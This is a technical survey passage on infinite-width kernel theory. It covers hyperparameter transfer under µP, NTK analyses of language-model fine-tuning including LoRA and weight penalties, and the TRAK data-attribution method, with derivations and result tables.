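The difference between neighbouring widths can understate the distance to the limit. If the error falls as $N^{-b}$, the distance from the width-$N$ network to the limit is $1/(2^b-1)$ times the difference between the networks of width $N/2$ and $N$. This factor is 1 for $b=1$, 2.4 for $b=0.5$ and 5.3 for $b=0.25$. On a hard task, networks of two neighbouring widths may therefore behave almost identically even though a much wider network would behave differently.

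The other main use is hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning the learning rate on a small network and using it for a large one. In the transformer experiments that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best learning rate fell with width under standard parameterisation and stayed nearly constant under µP. A simple model may explain why transfer can succeed before the loss is close to its infinite-width value. Suppose the final loss at width $N$ and learning rate $\eta$ is $\ell(\eta)+b(\eta)/N$, with both functions smooth. The best learning rate then differs from its infinite-width value by order $1/N$. Because the loss is flat near its minimum, using the small network's learning rate on a very wide network raises the loss by only order $1/N^2$.

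That model assumes a $1/N$ correction, which Vyas and colleagues did not find late in training. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that µP theory is asymptotic and does not fully explain how well transfer works, since practical widths are far smaller than the datasets. They cite evidence that a few spectral statistics converge quickly as width grows and largely determine the best hyperparameters. Transfer across widths is well supported by experiment, but it is still worth checking at two or three widths for a new architecture.

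### Which kernel tools survive

| Tool | Fixed kernel | Feature-learning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Final prediction | One linear solve with a kernel known in advance | The same formula under weight decay or Langevin noise, after solving for the kernel |
| Training path | Matrix exponential | Numerical solution, with simpler equations for linear networks |
| Basis for the target | Eigenfunctions known before training | Eigenfunctions change with the labels and with time |
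| Test error against $n$ | One formula covers every $n$ | A new solution for each $n$ and each set of labels |
| Error from finite width | Comparison with the linearised network | Comparison across widths |
| Kernel entries to store for $T$ time steps | $n^2$ | Up to $(nT)^2$ per layer |

Losing the fixed eigenbasis matters most to someone who wants to explain what a network learns, because the initial eigenvalues no longer determine when each component of the error disappears. The learning-curve formula also fails because the kernel now depends on the training labels. Solvable models recover some of this analysis, such as the two-layer linear model in which feature learning changes the scaling exponent for hard targets, but they assume much simpler networks.

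The computation required also limits the use of the Bayesian kernels. Their min-max problem has no time steps, so each layer needs only $n\times n$ matrices. But for nonlinear networks, every iteration has to estimate an $n$-dimensional integral by sampling, and Lauditi and colleagues name solvers that need less computation as a goal for future work. Their examples use between 100 and about 1,000 images, while kernel regression on 10,000 is routine.

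### Is the fixed-kernel limit the wrong one to study?

Simon and colleagues argue for using a feature-learning limit because every definition of feature learning requires at least that hidden activations change. They add that linearised networks overestimate how much data a task needs and leave out the nonconvex optimisation of real training. Since most tasks require feature learning, they consider µP the right way to scale a network.

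The same paper also argues for keeping the linearised network as a solvable model, much as physicists keep the harmonic oscillator. The linearised network's test error follows from the kernel and the data. The model reproduces double descent and power-law learning curves, and it shows how an architecture favours some functions over others. No feature-learning theory yet does all of this for nonlinear networks on real data.

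The two positions are compatible if the fixed kernel is used only as a baseline. It is the wrong description of a network whose kernel changed, and a better formula for the fixed kernel's test error will not fix that. But as a baseline, it helps estimate how much of the network's performance would remain without feature learning. The cleanest comparison is between networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data at small $\gamma_0$ and at $\gamma_0=1$, so that only the strength of feature learning differs. A difference between a µP network and a closed-form NTK would mix feature learning with the effects of finite width, the optimiser and the stopping time.

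The feature-learning limit also has a weakness. Simon and colleagues describe a widespread belief, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. It implies that finite size saves computation but usually worsens performance. Narrower ensembles performed better in the noisy-label experiment of Vyas and colleagues, which looks like a counterexample, though early stopping might have given the wider networks the same benefit.

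In practice, developers of large models usually increase data and parameters together, but both infinite-width limits hold the dataset fixed. Simon and colleagues expect that explaining this scaling will require limits in which data and parameters both grow. Vyas and colleagues make no claim about width and training time growing together.

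## Linearising around trained weights: fine-tuning and data attribution

A network can learn features during pretraining and still behave almost like a fixed kernel during fine-tuning, the shorter run that adapts it to a new task. The Taylor expansion behind the linearised network can be taken around any weights, not only random ones. Its accuracy depends on how far the weights move from the starting point and how quickly the gradients change along the way. Expanding around a network's final weights also gives a method for tracing predictions back to training examples.

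### Why fine-tuning can be lazy after feature learning

In the earlier two-layer linear model with one training input, the kernel $K$ and output $f$ keep $K^2-4f^2$ constant under mean-field scaling. Pretraining from $f=0$ to $f=1$ raises the kernel by 41 per cent, from 2 to 2.83. Fine-tuning to a new target of 1.1 then raises it by only 5 per cent, to 2.97. Fine-tuning is also lazier by the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, with $\kappa=0.035$ compared with 0.5 for pretraining, mainly because it starts much closer to its target.

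The theorems about random initialisation do not imply this, because pretrained weights are not independent Gaussian draws. Width does not explain it either, since the 5 per cent is the same at every width. A kernel analysis of fine-tuning therefore has to use the NTK at the pretrained weights, and needs separate evidence that the weights stay close to their pretrained values during fine-tuning.

### An infinite-width argument for pretrained models

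In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) extend the infinite-width theory to networks that start from pretrained weights. They call a task natural if the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs tends to zero on every example as the pretrained model widens. An infinitely wide pretrained model would then solve the task before fine-tuning. They prove that, for natural tasks and networks whose outputs stay finite but can still change, fine-tuning follows the first-order expansion and leaves the gradients nearly unchanged.

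This is a strong assumption, because it means that fine-tuning has little room to improve the model in the limit. Real pretrained models can have much more room to improve. On QNLI, a two-class task about whether a sentence answers a question, the pretrained model scored 51 per cent, close to chance.

A prompt can make a task more natural. Fine-tuning with a prompt adds text such as "It was ___." to a film review and compares the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" in the gap, instead of attaching a new classification layer to the model. Malladi and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter language model pretrained to fill such gaps. On the film-review task SST-2, with 64 examples per class, kernel regression was 0.5 percentage points less accurate than fine-tuning when the prompt was used and 7.9 points less accurate when it wasn't.

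They also derive a kernel for the early steps of Adam, which depend on the signs of the gradient's entries and hardly on their sizes:

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta f(x')\big).$$

This kernel is not symmetric. A symmetric version with signs on both sides does not follow from the derivation, but it reached 82 per cent accuracy on TREC, a question-classification task, against 21 per cent for the derived kernel. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the derived kernel did worse because its asymmetry requires an unusual solver.

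### Where kernel predictions matched fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues tested 14 language tasks with five random training sets each. The table compares prompted fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent with regression on the pretrained NTK, for 16 and 512 training examples per class. The numbers are percentage accuracies, except for MRPC, where they are F1 scores.

| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 | Kernel, 16 | Fine-tuning, 512 | Kernel, 512 |
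|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 93.3 | 93.2 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 73.9 | 73.4 | 89.2 | 80.7 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 62.1 | 60.1 | 81.9 | 76.1 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 59.2 | 53.0 | 78.4 | 67.4 |
| TREC (question types) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 97.2 | 88.2 |

They conclude that the kernel solves 12 of the 14 tasks, and that fine-tuning on 8 of those shows kernel behaviour. The criteria are lenient. To solve a task, the kernel has to reach 90 per cent of the fine-tuned score. On SST-2 that threshold is 80.1, and the pretrained model already scores 79.0. To show kernel behaviour, the linearised model has to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and kernel entries may change by an average relative distance of up to 2, which would allow a typical entry to triple.

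The tasks differ more clearly in the share of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning that the linearised model recovers. With 64 examples per class and Adam, it recovered 93 per cent on SST-2, 40 per cent on QNLI and 35 per cent on MNLI.

Malladi and colleagues attribute most failures to unnatural prompts. The TREC prompt adds only a colon, and the MNLI prompt puts "Maybe" between two sentences, which is often ungrammatical. This explanation fits their theory, but it was made after the fact and does not account for RTE, another entailment task, where the pretrained model was near chance and the kernel still did about as well as fine-tuning. On AG News, a news-topic task, the kernel was accurate even though fine-tuning with Adam did not behave like it. Malladi and colleagues think that fine-tuning with a small learning rate could have solved the task in a kernel-like way, but that tuning for the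 best accuracy led to a larger one.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, where $B$ has only $k$ columns and $A$ only $k$ rows. If $B$ starts random and $A$ starts at zero, then at the first step $B$ has zero gradient and the gradient of $A$ is $B^\top\nabla_W f$, a random projection of the full gradient. Malladi and colleagues prove that, for large enough $k$, this projection nearly preserves the kernel, so if kernel dynamics describe full fine-tuning, almost the same dynamics describe LoRA.

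The common choice of $k=8$ is not large. If a matrix's gradient has rank one, projection typically changes its contribution to a diagonal kernel entry by 50 per cent. If 24 such matrices contribute equally, the error in the whole entry falls to about 10 per cent. In practice, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on several of the prompted tasks.

### A penalty that keeps the weights close

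One can also force the weights to stay close. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the sum of squared errors, where $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights. Let $M_1$ bound how fast the training outputs change with the weights, and $M_2$ how fast their gradients do. Under gradient flow,

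$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le 2M_1\|r(0)\|\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}.$$

The errors push the weights at a speed of at most $2M_1\|r(0)\|$, and the penalty pulls them back at $\lambda$ times their distance from $\theta_0$. That distance is therefore at most $2M_1\|r(0)\|\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $t=100$, the last factor is about 10. Without the penalty, it would be $t$, which is 100 here and keeps growing.

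Their bound on the gap to the linearised model is less useful:

$$\|f_t-f_t^{\rm lin}\|\le 2M_1^2\|r(0)\|\left(\frac{4M_2\|r(0)\|}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right).$$

With the same $\lambda$ and $t$, the last factor is 90. As $\lambda$ grows, the term with $M_2$ disappears but the 1 remains, so the bound approaches $2M_1^2\|r(0)\|\,t$. The bound does not vanish because the derivation penalises the real network but not the linearised one. A strong penalty holds the real network at its pretrained outputs while the linearised network fits the targets. The penalty alone would create a gap even for an exactly linear model, where $M_2=0$.

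Neither residual can exceed its starting size, so the gap between them is at most $2\|r(0)\|$. For large $\lambda$, the bound is tighter than this only until $t=1/M_1^2$, roughly the time a fixed kernel takes to learn its fastest component.

Penalising both networks equally fixes the problem. The same steps then give

$$\|f_t-f_t^{\rm lin}\|\le\frac{10\,M_1^2M_2\|r(0)\|^2}{\lambda^2}$$

at all times, provided the weights stay in the region where $M_1$ and $M_2$ apply. The penalised linearised network converges to kernel ridge regression with the pretrained NTK and a ridge of $\lambda/2$. A very large $\lambda$ still isn't attractive, because it also shrinks what the network can learn.

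### What the penalty did in practice

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, cross-entropy and AdamW, so their theorems do not strictly cover the experiments. The table gives results for SST-2 and for CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

| $\lambda$ | CoLA: weight movement | Output gap | Accuracy (%) | SST-2: weight movement | Output gap | Accuracy (%) |
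|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

Stronger penalties consistently reduced the weight movement but did not consistently reduce the output gap. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.5 cut the movement by 72 per cent but widened the gap. On CoLA, the strongest penalty cut the movement by 71 per cent but the gap by only 28 per cent. If curvature were the only source of the gap, the gap should shrink roughly with the square of the movement, which in both cases would mean a reduction of more than 90 per cent. A linearised model trained without the penalty would leave a remaining gap of this kind.

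Up to $\lambda=10$, accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the unpenalised run. At $\lambda=50$ it fell by 5 points on CoLA and 2 on SST-2. The output gaps are also hard to interpret without knowing how much fine-tuning changed the outputs in total.

The experiments used a selective penalty, which acts only where pulling the weights back would not raise the loss. In an exactly linear model under gradient flow, pulling the whole weight vector back always raises the loss, so a penalty of this kind would never act. The weights can therefore be less constrained than the stated $\lambda$ suggests.

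### Does the kernel's spectrum predict performance?

If fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel, the kernel's spectrum should help predict the result. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the NTK of the LoRA parameters on 32 training examples, added $\sigma=10^{-4}$ to every eigenvalue, and calculated the condition number. This took 33 seconds for CoLA, compared with 187 seconds for fine-tuning, and about four minutes for Yelp reviews, compared with almost 13 hours for fine-tuning.

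With LoRA on the query and value matrices of the first and last layers, ranking four tasks by condition number gave the same order as ranking them by training and evaluation loss. Yelp ranked ahead of IMDb film reviews, though IMDb had the higher accuracy. Within a task, the condition number was little help. On Yelp, it ranged from 39 to 4,167 across different choices of layers and matrices, but accuracy stayed between 88.20 and 88.24 per cent. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suggest that $\sigma$ should change with the kind and number of trained parameters.

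The smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, so the measure is roughly the largest eigenvalue divided by $\sigma$. It mostly reflects the kernel's overall scale and is a poor guide to whether the kernel suits the labels. The theoretical bounds concern training error, and with a smallest eigenvalue near zero, the upper bound is hardly lower than the error from always predicting zero. The evidence supports using the measure to rank tasks quickly and roughly, but not to choose layers.

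### Longer fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The kernel can match fine-tuning less closely with more data and longer training. On MRPC, it was 0.5 points behind fine-tuning with 16 examples per class, 3.6 with 64 and 8.5 with 512. The maximum number of training steps also rose, from about 1,000 to 33,000, so the effects of data and training length can't be separated. The gap on SST-2 stayed at or below 1 point, and on TREC it shrank from 24 points to 9. Malladi and colleagues limit their theory of Adam to early training, and a small gap in a few-shot run is weak evidence that the gap would be small in a long one.

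Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that neither group tested. The model generates its own training examples, so the training inputs change as the model does. Even with a frozen kernel, the closed-form solution would not apply because it assumes a fixed training set, and the linearised model would have to generate its own data. Many recipes penalise divergence between the new and original output probabilities, but this constrains the outputs and not the weights, so the movement bound does not apply.

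### Checking a fine-tuning run

The general tests for kernel drift also work here, with the pretrained weights as the starting point. A practical order is:

1. Fix the prompt, the optimiser and the set of trainable parameters. If the model needs a new output layer, train that layer alone first and use the result as $\theta_0$.
2. After fine-tuning, insert the final weights into the expansion around $\theta_0$ and evaluate it on held-out inputs. This takes one forward-mode derivative per input and no further training.
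3. Divide the error of these outputs by the total change from fine-tuning. If the error is already large, the linear approximation has failed.
4. If it is small, run the linearised control as well, with the same penalty. Step 2 borrows the real network's final weights, so it cannot show whether linearised training would have found them.
5. Measure the kernel during the run as well as at the end. In the linear model, fine-tuning from $f=1$ to $f=-1$ takes the kernel from 2.83 down to 2 and back to 2.83, so a comparison of the end points would miss the change.
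6. Repeat the comparison at the longest training time and largest learning rate of interest.

### Data attribution with the trained kernel

Data attribution measures how much each training example contributed to a prediction. The direct method is to remove each example in turn and retrain, which takes one run per example. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the contributions by linearising the network around its final weights $\theta^*$.

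They define the output for a labelled example as $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1+e^{-f})$. Replacing $f$ with its linear expansion turns training into logistic regression with the parameter gradients as inputs, and statisticians have a standard formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. To save computation, Park and colleagues randomly project each gradient to a short vector $\phi_i$ and simplify the formula. The score of training example $i$ for a test example $z$ becomes

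$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the $\phi_i$. A score is large when the two gradients are similar in a direction that few other examples share, and when the model is not already confident about the training example. Suppose the projected gradients are single numbers, 1, 1 and 2 for three training examples and 1 for the test example, and the model gives the correct classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The scores are then 0.083, 0.017 and 0.033. The first two examples have identical gradients, but the first matters five times as much. The full method also combines several models trained on random subsets of the data, and shrinks small scores to zero.

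### Testing attribution by retraining

Park and colleagues test the scores by using them to predict what happens when the training set changes. They draw 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, and train five networks on each. For a given test example, the predicted output for a subset is the sum of the scores of the training examples in it, and the real output is the average over the five networks. They compute the rank correlation between predicted and real outputs across the 100 subsets, then average it over 2,000 test examples.

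They ran this test on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on the language model BERT fine-tuned on QNLI. TRAK's scores correlated with the retrained outputs about as well as those from datamodels, a method that fits its scores directly to the results of thousands of retrained networks. TRAK needed on average over 100 times less computation. Standard influence functions, which also rely on a local approximation, correlated much less well.

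A rank correlation tests only whether the predicted outputs are in the right order, not whether their sizes are right. The test also removes half the data at once, so errors in individual scores can average out when the scores are summed. The test is therefore better evidence about the effect of removing large groups of examples than about the effect of removing one.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse the effect of deleting a single example. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of parameters and $B$ the length of the true parameter vector, which they assume to be large. Up to logarithmic and similar factors, an example's influence is of order $B^2/n$ on its own prediction and at most of order $B/n$ on an unrelated one. Their bounds on the linearisation error are of the same two orders, so the error can be as large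 as the influence. The leave-one-out formula adds an error smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

Projection to $k$ dimensions also distorts the scores, multiplying the related pair's score by about $k/d$ and the unrelated pair's by about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With $B=100$ and $k/d=1/100$, the ratio between strong and weak scores falls from about 100 to 10. Experiments by Tong and colleagues confirm that strong influences still stand out but the exact ranking is unreliable. TRAK is therefore suitable for shortlisting influential examples to check by retraining. The main proofs require fewer parameters than training examples, whereas BERT has about 110 million parameters and QNLI about 105,000 training examples.

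### Why attribution does not show that the kernel was fixed

Simon and colleagues list data attribution as one of the areas where deep learning theory already supports practice. TRAK uses the NTK from that theory, but its formula does not require infinite width or a kernel that stayed constant during training. The real and linearised losses have the same gradient at $\theta^*$, so if training reached a minimum of the real loss, $\theta^*$ is also a minimum of the linearised loss, no matter how much the kernel changed.

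The features in $\phi_i$ also come from the whole training set, including the examples whose removal TRAK tries to predict. A network retrained on half the data starts again from random weights, or from the pretrained ones, and learns its own features. A high correlation shows that gradient similarities at the trained weights predict the outputs of such networks well enough to rank the subsets, but not that a single kernel describes training in any of the runs.

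The tests include cases where other evidence counts against a fixed kernel. Fort and colleagues saw the kernels of CIFAR-10 ResNets rotate rapidly early in training. Malladi and colleagues did not find consistent kernel behaviour on some tasks, including QNLI, although they used a different language model and far fewer examples. To test for a fixed kernel using attribution, one would compute the scores from gradients at the starting weights and evaluate them on the same retrained networks. If they predicted the retrained outputs as well as the scores from the trained weights did, that would support a fixed kernel, and a much lower correlation would count against one.
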